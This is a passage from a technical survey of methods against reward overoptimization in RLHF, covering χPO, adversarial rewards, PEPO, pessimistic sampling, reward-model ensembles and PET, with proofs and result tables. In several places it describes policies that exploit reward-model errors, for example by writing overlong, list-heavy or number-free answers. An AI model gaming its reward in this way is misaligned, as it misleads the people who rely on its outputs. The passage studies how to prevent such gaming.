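Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. A policy $\pi$ is optimal under a KL penalty when the reward is $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. DPO treats this expression as the policy's implied reward and puts it into the Bradley–Terry likelihood.

The same substitution almost works for χ², with $\beta\,\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ as the implied reward. It fails when the best policy gives some response a probability of zero, because the formula then no longer determines that response's reward. Huang and colleagues keep a KL term next to the χ² term, which rules out zero probabilities. Their method, χPO, maximizes

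$$\sum_i\log\sigma\left(\beta\,\varphi\left(\frac{\pi(y_i^w\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i^w\mid x_i)}\right)-\beta\,\varphi\left(\frac{\pi(y_i^l\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i^l\mid x_i)}\right)\right),\qquad \varphi(z)=z+\log z,$$

with the difference inside the sigmoid clipped to the range from $-2R$ to $2R$. DPO has $\log z$ in place of $\varphi(z)$. Making a response ten times as likely raises its implied reward by $2.3\beta$ in DPO and by $11.3\beta$ in χPO, so a much smaller change in the policy is enough to fit the same comparisons.

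With probability at least $1-\delta$, and up to a constant, the loss of χPO relative to any policy $\pi^\star$ is at most

$$V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi^\star)\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies and $V$ limits the gaps between implied rewards. The factor $e^{2R}$ is 7 for $R=1$ and 22,000 for $R=5$. It has the same origin as the exponential factor in Zhu and colleagues' radius. The bound also assumes a $\beta$ tuned to $C(\pi^\star)$, which nobody knows in advance. A fixed default gives a bound proportional to $C(\pi^\star)$ instead of its square root.

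A more serious limitation is that $C(\pi^\star)$ can be very large because it is a ratio for whole responses, and Huang and colleagues think their technique cannot achieve a refinement like Zhu and colleagues' coverage norm. The penalty is correspondingly severe. At $R/\beta=10$, no response can gain more probability than best-of-11 sampling could give it.

Huang and colleagues tested χPO on summarizing Reddit posts, using a 1-billion-parameter language model. The table gives the summaries' win rates against a baseline in percent, as judged by GPT-4o, with standard errors over three runs.

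| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

In the usual DPO setting, $\beta=0.05$ and one pass, DPO and χPO perform about equally well. χPO is better at tolerating a badly chosen $\beta$ or too much training. Part of this advantage arises because the methods are compared at equal $\beta$, where χPO has the stronger penalty, and the table has no DPO run with $\beta$ above 0.05. χPO also declines after four passes at $\beta=0.05$ but not at the smaller $\beta$, which the theory does not predict.

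### Adversarial rewards and the supervised loss

Another approach keeps the KL penalty and makes the reward itself pessimistic. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, choose the policy by

$$\max_\pi\min_r\Big\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)-r(x,y')-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]+\mathcal L(r)\Big\},$$

where $y$ comes from the policy, $y'$ comes from a baseline policy, and $\mathcal L(r)$ is the average negative log-likelihood of the comparisons. A reward function that makes the policy look worse lowers the first term, but one that fits the comparisons poorly raises the second. The minimum is therefore at an unfavorable reward function that still fits the data fairly well. Zhu and colleagues' ellipsoid sets a hard limit on the misfit, whereas here $\eta$ sets its price.

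Searching over reward functions for every candidate policy would be very expensive. If the order of the maximum and the minimum can be swapped, the best policy for each fixed $r$ is the familiar $\pi_r\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$. Substituting the DPO formula for $r$ then leaves a single minimization over policies:

$$\min_\pi\Big\{\eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi(y'\mid x)\big]+\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi)\Big\}.$$

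The first term is the ordinary supervised loss for imitating the baseline's responses, and the second is the DPO loss. In practice, Liu and colleagues use the dataset's preferred responses as the baseline.

In a small example with three responses, $a$, $b$ and $c$, the only comparison is one that $a$ wins against $b$. Any policy that never produces $b$ minimizes the DPO loss, however it divides its probability between $a$ and the bad response $c$. The supervised term favors $a$ over $c$. DPO is known to reduce the probability of preferred responses during training. In experiments with two models of about 7 billion parameters, adding the supervised term kept that probability notably higher.

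For the max-min problem, Liu and colleagues prove a loss of order $1/\sqrt n$ in raw reward, with a factor of $(1+e^R)^2$, as long as the data cover the difference between the competing policy and the baseline. To extend the guarantee to the practical method, they need to swap the max and the min, which they can do if the class of reward functions is convex, meaning that the average of any two members is also a member. Huang and colleagues object that neural networks do not satisfy this condition, and prove that the practical method fails on the same construction where KL regularization fails.

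The objection uses a class of only two reward functions, one favoring each rare response. When the data include neither response, both functions fit equally well and give the same value after the swap, so the method can choose the wrong one. If the class also contained their average, the minimum would fall there, and the policy would gain nothing by favoring either rare response. The objection therefore refutes the general guarantee, but how much it matters in practice depends on how closely a large network can approximate such averages, which a class of two functions cannot show.

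The measured gains over DPO are modest. GPT-4 preferred the method's answers to DPO's in 56 percent of 150 cases for one model and 54 percent for the other, both within two standard errors of an even split. On MT-Bench, a chat benchmark scored from 1 to 10, the method scored 7.38 to DPO's 7.28 with one model and 7.92 to 7.69 with the other.

### When nobody knows where the data came from

The guarantee for χPO assumes that the reference policy generated the compared responses, and the adversarial method needs a baseline that the data cover. Public datasets often contain responses from many models, some of them proprietary, whose probabilities are unavailable. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) proposes PEPO, which does not need these probabilities.

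PEPO splits the comparisons into $L$ disjoint subsets and trains one policy on each, using small add-on parameter matrices and a version of the DPO loss that infers smaller reward gaps from the same comparisons. The final policy follows the most sceptical member of the ensemble for each response:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{out}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\min_{\ell}\;\pi_\ell(y\mid x)\,e^{-\zeta_\ell(x)}.$$

The correction $\zeta_\ell(x)$ puts the members' implied rewards on a common zero point, which the comparisons alone cannot determine. Leaving the correction aside, if one policy gives three responses probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another gives them 0.6, 0 and 0.4, the minimums are 0.6, 0 and 0, so PEPO always returns the first response. Training the members on disjoint subsets helps because their errors are then independent. If each member is as likely to overrate a response as to underrate it,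 all five members of an ensemble overrate it only about 3 percent of the time.

Summing the minimum over all possible responses is infeasible, so the exact method draws a response from one member and accepts it with a probability equal to the lowest probability any member gives it, divided by the drawing member's own. This takes many attempts when the members have no likely response in common. An approximation that needs less compute normalizes the minimum at each token.

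Barla and colleagues prove a single-policy guarantee for reward minus the KL penalty, assuming a finite table of prompts and responses. This assumption is a strong restriction: the correction $\zeta_\ell(x)$, for example, averages over other comparisons for the same prompt, and a new user's prompt has none. In their experiments, PEPO improved on DPO for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and one with 34 billion. The number of subsets mattered more than the adjustment to the loss.

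### Pessimistic sampling without training

In best-of-$n$ sampling, the number of samples $n$ takes the place of a penalty coefficient. No response becomes more than $n$ times as likely as under the reference policy, so $C(\pi)\le n$ and the reward model's average error grows by a factor of at most $\sqrt n$. The error can come close to this bound. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the error $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, all of the error may come from 1 response in 100 that the reward model scores 1 when it is worth 0. Best-of-100 has a 63 percent chance of drawing such a response, and best-of-1,000 almost always does.

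Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that best-of-n degrades once $n$ passes a critical value. They also prove that any method using the reference policy and the same reward model can lose at least $\tfrac14\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$ relative to some policy with coverage coefficient at most $C$. With a well-chosen $n$, best-of-n achieves the best possible loss when $\pi^\star/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is small for every response, but not when the ratio is small only on average.

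A pessimistic alternative to best-of-n draws $n$ responses and accepts each with a probability determined by its χ² weight, $\max\{0,1+(\hat r-\lambda)/\beta\}$. The strength of selection then depends on $\beta$, and more samples only bring the result closer to the intended policy. The method attains the best possible rate, and its guarantee does not weaken as $n$ grows. On the grade-school math problems in GSM8K, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as $n$ increased, while the accuracy of the pessimistic method did not fall. The method requires tuning $\beta$ instead of $n$, but more computation no longer does harm.

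### The case for the greedy estimate

All these methods add caution to the KL penalty or replace it. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, prove that the penalty is enough by itself when it is part of the goal. They score a policy by its penalized value,

$$V_\beta(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[r^\star]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $r^\star$ is the true reward. Their method is ordinary RLHF, which returns $\hat\pi\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(\hat r/\beta)$. Its loss satisfies

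$$\max_\pi V_\beta(\pi)-V_\beta(\hat\pi)\le\frac1\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\big[(\hat r-r^\star)^2\big],$$

where $\pi'$ is the best policy for some reward function between $\hat r$ and $r^\star$. The error enters squared because the penalized value has a smooth peak, and a small step away from a smooth peak costs very little. Since the squared error shrinks as $1/n$, a loss of $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\epsilon$ comparisons, compared with $1/\epsilon^2$ for χPO. Earlier analyses had reached this rate with pessimism.

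The proof needs the data to cover only the reference policy, because the policies $\hat\pi$ and $\pi'$ give no response more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times its reference probability (for rewards between 0 and 1). This is the same exponential that Huang and colleagues hold against the KL penalty, and it reappears in the number of comparisons that the theorem requires:

$$n\ge\frac{6}{\beta}\,e^{2/\beta+1}\;\frac{C_{\mathrm{ref}}\log(N/\delta)}{\epsilon}.$$

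$C_{\mathrm{ref}}$ measures how well the data cover the reference policy, and $N$ is the number of candidate reward functions. The factor before the fraction is 120 at $\beta=1$ and 80 billion at $\beta=0.1$. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential is necessary. Their simulations used $\beta=1$, six possible responses and a learner that gathered new comparisons, so the simulations do not test a weak penalty on fixed data.

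The example with two rare responses shows that some exponential growth is unavoidable. Suppose the data contain $e^{1/(4\beta)}$ comparisons, about 70 billion at $\beta=0.01$, and neither rare response appears in them. The best penalized policy depends on which rare response is good, and the data do not contain that information. Every method, pessimistic or not, therefore loses about a quarter of a point of penalized value in at least one of the two cases. Pessimism still limits the loss. At $n=1{,}000$ and $\beta=0.05$, always writing the safe response has a penalized value of 0.47, while the greedy policy that favors the wrong rare response has a value of −0.33.

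The results of Wu and Huang are therefore compatible and differ mainly in how they measure success. A policy within $\epsilon$ of the best penalized value can fall short of $\pi^\star$ in raw reward by as much as $\epsilon+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\star\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. If $\pi^\star$ always produces a response that the reference policy produces one time in 100, the divergence is 4.6, and keeping the second term below 0.05 requires a $\beta$ of about 0.011. The exponential in the greedy theorem is then about $e^{184}$. The χPO bound requires about half a million comparisons for a loss of 0.1, up to constant and logarithmic factors.

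The same contrast appears when preferences need not follow the Bradley–Terry model and can be cyclic. In the χPO paper, Huang and colleagues prove that single-policy coverage is then not enough for any method to guarantee a small loss, however large the dataset. Wu and colleagues obtain a guarantee in this setting, but again for a penalized objective, and with a factor that grows as $e^{8/\beta}$.

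Developers who want to stay close to the reference policy, for instance to preserve fluency and earlier training, have good reason to measure performance by penalized value, and with a strong penalty they need no further pessimism. If the penalty serves only to guard against errors in the reward model, raw reward is the right measure. That goal requires small values of $\beta$, at which the greedy theorem offers little protection.

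## Reward-model ensembles and other measures of uncertainty

A divergence penalty discourages every response that the reference policy rarely produces, even when the reward model scores that response accurately. Ensembles let developers penalize more selectively, by scoring each response with several reward models and lowering the combined score where the models disagree.

### Three rules for combining scores

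Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining the scores $R_1,\dots,R_k$ that $k$ reward models give to a response, namely the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus $\lambda$ times the variance:

$$\bar R=\frac1k\sum_i R_i,\qquad \min_i R_i,\qquad \bar R-\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_i\big(R_i-\bar R\big)^2.$$

The table applies them to three responses, each with scores from five models.

| Response | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance rule, $\lambda=0.5$ |
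|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| B | 3.0, 0.5, 0.6, 0.4, 1.0 | 1.10 | 0.4 | 0.63 |
| C | 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.00 | 2.0 | 2.00 |

The mean ranks B above A because of a single score of 3.0, while the other two rules rank A above B. Response C represents a bad response that all five models overrate equally. It wins under every rule because disagreement between the models reveals only errors that they don't all share.

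Neither cautious rule has a proven probability of staying below the true reward, unlike the bound from the linear theory's confidence ellipsoid. The five models also trained on identical data and differed only in the random seed, which set the initial values of the scoring layer and the order of the comparisons. Their disagreement therefore reflects chance in training, and only indirectly the uncertainty from having few comparisons. Coste and colleagues gave every model all the data because reward models trained on less performed worse. PEPO instead splits the data among the policies in its ensemble.

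### The first experiments

In 2023, Coste and colleagues tested these rules with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy from Pythia, a family of open language models. The five reward models in the main experiments had 44 million parameters each. These models learned from comparisons on 46,000 prompts, and in one version the researchers flipped 25 percent of the labels to simulate disagreement among annotators.

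The best-of-n experiments used up to 12,500 samples. Ensembles ended with gold scores up to about 30 percent higher than the average single reward model when the labels were clean, and up to about 75 percent higher when they were noisy. The gold score never declined under the minimum or variance rule, but it did decline under the mean when labels were noisy. The paper reports the 30 and 75 percent figures for all three rules together, so part of the gain probably comes from averaging away noise.

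The team also trained policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimization but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped it without a notable loss in performance. With a single reward model, stopping overoptimization required a weight of 0.2, which lowered the final gold score considerably.

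The variance among the reward models helps explain the difference. With noisy labels, this variance grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean, but only about 20 percent under the variance rule. Training on the mean drew the policy towards responses on which the models disagreed.

### Human comparisons and separate pretraining

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favorable conclusion using human-labelled comparisons. Their two main tasks were summarizing Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, varying only the random seed. For each task, they fine-tuned each model five times, which gave 25 reward models per size. They could then compare ensembles whose members shared a pretraining run with ensembles whose members did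 not.

The 25 models performed almost identically on ordinary test data, where the largest ones predicted human choices between summaries with an average accuracy of 71.4 percent and a standard deviation of 0.8. Their scores diverged under optimization. When one model picked the best of 64 summaries, its own score rose by 2.21 points over a random draw. The rise was 1.96 when measured by models from the same pretraining run and 1.68 when measured by models from other runs. Comparing models that differ only in their fine-tuning seed therefore reveals less than half of the exaggeration revealed by comparing separately pretrained models.

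Comparisons determine a reward model's scores for each prompt only up to an additive constant, so the researchers had to deal with this constant before combining scores from different models. If one model scores every response to a prompt 5 points lower than the other models do, the minimum always comes from that model, and the ensemble acts like a single reward model. If all the constants are far apart, the median always comes from the model with the middle constant. The constants don't change how the mean ranks responses to a prompt, because they shift every response's mean score by the same amount.

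Eisenstein and colleagues fixed the constants by adding a small term to the training loss,

$$\eta\,\big(r(x,y^w)+r(x,y^l)\big)^2,\qquad \eta=0.01,$$

which pulls the two scores in each comparison towards opposite sides of zero. The midpoint of the compared responses then serves as the baseline, much like the reference vector in the linear theory. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, describes this step as crucial and often overlooked, since stray constants also inflate the measured disagreement.

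The next table gives best-of-n results for ensembles of five separately pretrained models, with 64 samples for summaries and 32 for assistant answers. Each figure is the percentage of prompts on which a larger reward model scored the selected response above one from the reference policy.

| Rule | Summaries, 220M | Summaries, 3B | Assistant, 220M | Assistant, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 68.5 | 85.3 | 72.7 | 77.9 |
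| Mean | 72.1 | 90.0 | 75.2 | 81.6 |
| Median | 71.5 | 88.9 | 74.9 | 79.8 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 73.1 | 89.5 | 74.8 | 79.7 |
| Minimum | 72.7 | 88.3 | 74.1 | 79.2 |

Every ensemble beats the single model, but the mean usually beats the cautious rules, and the minimum comes last among the ensembles in three of the four columns. One likely reason is that the minimum is noisier than the mean. If five scores carry independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation 1, the noise in their mean has a standard deviation of 0.45, compared with 0.67 for their minimum. The minimum is a better choice than the mean only if the models disagree much more about some responses than about others. The cautious rules lead slightly for summaries with the smallest reward models, where Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that variance is a bigger problem. Caution helped Coste and colleagues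 more, perhaps because they used even smaller reward models and far more samples.

Reinforcement learning optimizes more strongly against the reward model. For the assistant task with 220-million-parameter reward models, lowering the KL weight from 0.1 to 0.025 reduced the evaluator's score from 1.43 to −0.35 with a single reward model. With the mean of five separately pretrained models, the score fell only from 1.51 to 1.22. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean lowered the final score to 0.64. Most of the benefit in these experiments therefore came from averaging diverse models, and little came from pessimism. Policies trained against even the diverse ensembles overoptimized when the reward models were this small, but not when they were larger. Overoptimization appeared greater when a separate language model, PaLM 2, was used as the judge, perhaps because the evaluator was trained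 on the same comparisons as the reward models.

### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues also looked for specific failures in the trained policies. About 8 percent of the assistant answers in the comparison data were lists, but after training against an ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the original. In a third task, which rewarded factual accuracy in news summaries, the policy wrote short summaries that left out numbers. Individual reward models produced similar distortions, and combining them did not help because all the members scored these responses highly.

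This can happen even when the members do not agree exactly. Suppose that annotators slightly preferred longer responses, and that five reward models add between 0.9 and 1.1 points per unit of length, with a standard deviation of 0.1. For a response 10 units longer than usual, the bonus averages 10 points, with a standard deviation of 1. The disagreement grows with length, but the mean minus the standard deviation grows faster, reaching 9, so a policy that maximizes it will keep writing longer responses. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier findings that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for close decisions but underestimate it far from the training data, where optimization takes the policy.

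### One formula behind the three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the rules from a single principle. They replace the single score for a response with a probability distribution $p$ over its possible rewards. An imagined adversary may substitute a less favorable distribution $Q$, at a cost of $\beta$ times the KL divergence of $Q$ from $p$. The worst case is then

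$$\min_Q\big\{\mathbb E_Q[r]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\big\}=-\beta\log\mathbb E_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

The formula tends to the mean as $\beta$ grows, because the adversary can change less, and to the minimum as $\beta$ goes to zero. For a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, it equals $\mu-\sigma^2/(2\beta)$, which is the variance rule with $\lambda=1/(2\beta)$.

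The variance rule can subtract too much when scores are far from normally distributed, as response B's are. At $\beta=0.25$ the full formula gives B a value of 0.60, while the variance rule gives −0.79, well below the lowest of the five scores. Most of B's variance comes from its one high score, and the variance rule subtracts as much for a score above the mean as for one equally far below it.

Hahami and colleagues suggest using the coefficient of the policy's KL penalty as $\beta$, so that $\lambda$ doesn't need tuning. At the KL weight of 0.01 from Coste and colleagues' experiments, this would make $\lambda$ 50, whereas they report a training run with $\lambda=0.1$. The derivation permits separate coefficients, but then $\lambda$ needs tuning again. A variance estimated from five scores also has a relative error of about 71 percent. Hahami and colleagues report no experiments.

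### Cheaper estimates from a reward model's features

Five reward models take about five times the memory and computation of one. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) reduced both by giving a single language model three separate scoring layers and using the minimum of their scores. With a 1.3-billion-parameter policy and reward model and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, their method reached gold scores similar to those of three separate reward models, and it needed one pass through the training data instead of three. But the scoring layers share all their features, so an error in the features affects all of them. Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that separate pretraining would expose more such errors, but Ahmed and colleagues did not compare their method with an ensemble of separately pretrained models.

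AdvPO, from Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, is the closest practical relative of the linear theory. It needs only one reward model, whose last-layer features $e(x,y)$ it treats as fixed. With $g$ for the difference between the average features of the policy's responses and those of a set of reference responses, the worst scoring weights in the confidence region lower the policy's estimated advantage by

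$$b\,\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1}g},\qquad M=\lambda I+\sum_{i}\sum_{y\in\{y_i^w,\,y_i^l\}}e(x_i,y)\,e(x_i,y)^\top,$$

where $b$ is the radius of the region and $\lambda$ is now a small stabilizing constant. This is the pessimistic penalty of Zhu and colleagues with the reference responses as the baseline. One difference is that $M$ adds up the features of single responses instead of the differences within pairs. A feature that both responses in every pair share therefore counts as well explored, although the comparisons say nothing about its value.

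Zhang and colleagues argue that penalizing each response separately, as the ensemble rules do, is too cautious. Suppose the weight of some feature is uncertain by ±1, and the policy gives half its responses a feature value of 3 and the other half −3. Separate penalties subtract 3 points from every response. But any error in the weight that makes one half worse than estimated makes the other half better by the same amount. The errors cancel in the policy's average reward, so their method, AdvPO, subtracts nothing. Because AdvPO protects only the average over prompts, a user with a particular prompt may still get an overrated response.

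In experiments with a 7-billion-parameter policy, GPT-4 and human annotators judged AdvPO's summaries better than ordinary PPO's 75 percent of the time and worse 18 percent of the time. For assistant answers, AdvPO won 31 percent of comparisons and lost 20 percent. Part of the advantage comes from the reference responses, since AdvPO won 55 percent of the summary comparisons and lost 39 percent against a version of PPO that also used them. AdvPO also beat a version with separate penalties by 67 percent to 30. According to the paper's description, that version did not use reference responses, so the result does not isolate the effect of penalizing the average.

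*RewardUQ*, a wider comparison, found that no uncertainty estimate was consistently best. It tested ensembles of small scoring networks, ensembles of add-on parameter matrices, random dropout of parts of the network, and a Bayesian version of the linear scoring layer. Methods were judged on whether they were confident when they predicted the human choice correctly and uncertain when they did not. The size and earlier training of the underlying language model mattered most, and methods that rely on fixed features benefited greatly from a model that had already learned from millions of comparisons. The study did not train any policies, so it cannot show which estimate best prevents overoptimization.

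### Penalizing unfamiliar responses

Even if all members of an ensemble overrate the same strange response, it may still be possible to detect that the response is unusual. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, use this idea for best-of-n. They train a small network to predict the internal features that the reward model computes for typical responses. The predictions tend to be poor on unfamiliar responses, so the method subtracts a constant multiple of the squared prediction error from the reward. Training the predictor requires prompts and sampled responses but no human labels. Adding the error term instead of subtracting it gives an exploration bonus known as curiosity.

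Larger predictor networks predicted the reward model's features more accurately but led to worse answers being selected. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the larger networks also predicting the features of unfamiliar responses well. Replacing the reward model's features with those of a random network lowered accuracy on the GSM8K math problems from 81.0 to 74.9 percent, with 512 samples and the same penalty strength.

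The main experiments used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a predictor trained only on responses to GSM8K questions. The table shows percent accuracy at the best number of samples and at 512 samples, for GSM8K and two harder problem sets.

| Selection by | GSM8K, best / 512 | MATH-500, best / 512 | BigBench-Hard, best / 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 79.3 / 71.5 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 17.3 / 1.7 |
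| Reward minus penalty | 82.6 / 81.1 | 12.3 / 10.1 | 18.5 / 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 / 80.3 | 13.6 / 11.9 | 22.9 / 22.1 |

On GSM8K the penalty removes most of the decline. On the harder sets, ignoring the reward works best, so using the reward model made results worse. The method succeeded there by choosing typical answers rather than by correcting a useful but uncertain score. In one example from the paper, the answer the reward model scored highest was long, wrong and in the wrong format, while the penalty favored a short, correct answer in the requested format. Some of the gain may therefore come from better formatting. The method would also penalize an unusual but excellent answer as heavily as a strange and bad one.

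### Training the reward model to be pessimistic

PET, from Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, needs no separate estimate of uncertainty. It starts from an ordinary reward model and repeatedly looks for responses that the model may be overrating. At each step it samples up to 128 responses per prompt, usually 64, and takes the one with the highest score. It then adjusts the reward model to lower that score relative to the score of a reference response, while still fitting the human comparisons:

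$$\min_r\Big\{\mathbb E\big[r(x,y_{\text{best}})-r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big]+\beta\,\mathcal L(r)\Big\}.$$

The objective resembles the adversarial one of Liu, Lu and colleagues without the KL term, and $\beta$ now weights the misfit $\mathcal L(r)$. Best-of-n makes this objective practical because it finds the best response under the current reward model by sampling, without retraining a policy at every step.

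This search can find errors that an ensemble would miss. If every reward model in an ensemble overrates long answers, their scores agree. But long answers then keep winning the best-of-n selection, so PET lowers their scores as far as the comparisons allow. A later version of the paper, *Learning a Pessimistic Reward in RLHF*, reports that PET's reward model has little bias towards long responses, unlike the ordinary one.

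Xu and colleagues tested PET on Reddit summaries with 1-billion-parameter models, and a larger language model judged the models' summaries against human ones. Best-of-64 won 39.2 percent of comparisons when it used the pessimistic reward model and 32.0 percent when it used the ordinary one. The following table gives the results for PPO, with the KL divergence from the reference policy in parentheses.

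| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | Win rate without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2 (9.2) | 7.2 (192.6) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0 (11.6) | 40.8 (114.0) |

Without a KL penalty, training on the ordinary reward model fails almost completely, while training on the pessimistic one gives the best result in the table. But that result is only 0.6 points above ordinary RLHF with a KL penalty, so PET made the penalty unnecessary in this test without clearly improving on it. The gain was larger when the task was to continue movie reviews with positive sentiment, where PET scored 98.3 percent, DPO 95.0 and ordinary PPO with a KL penalty 91.8.

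The theoretical guarantee for PET covers only best-of-n policies. With 64 samples, such a policy has a KL divergence of at most 3.2 from the model it samples from. The successful PPO policy has a divergence of 114, so the evidence that PET is safe at that divergence is purely experimental.
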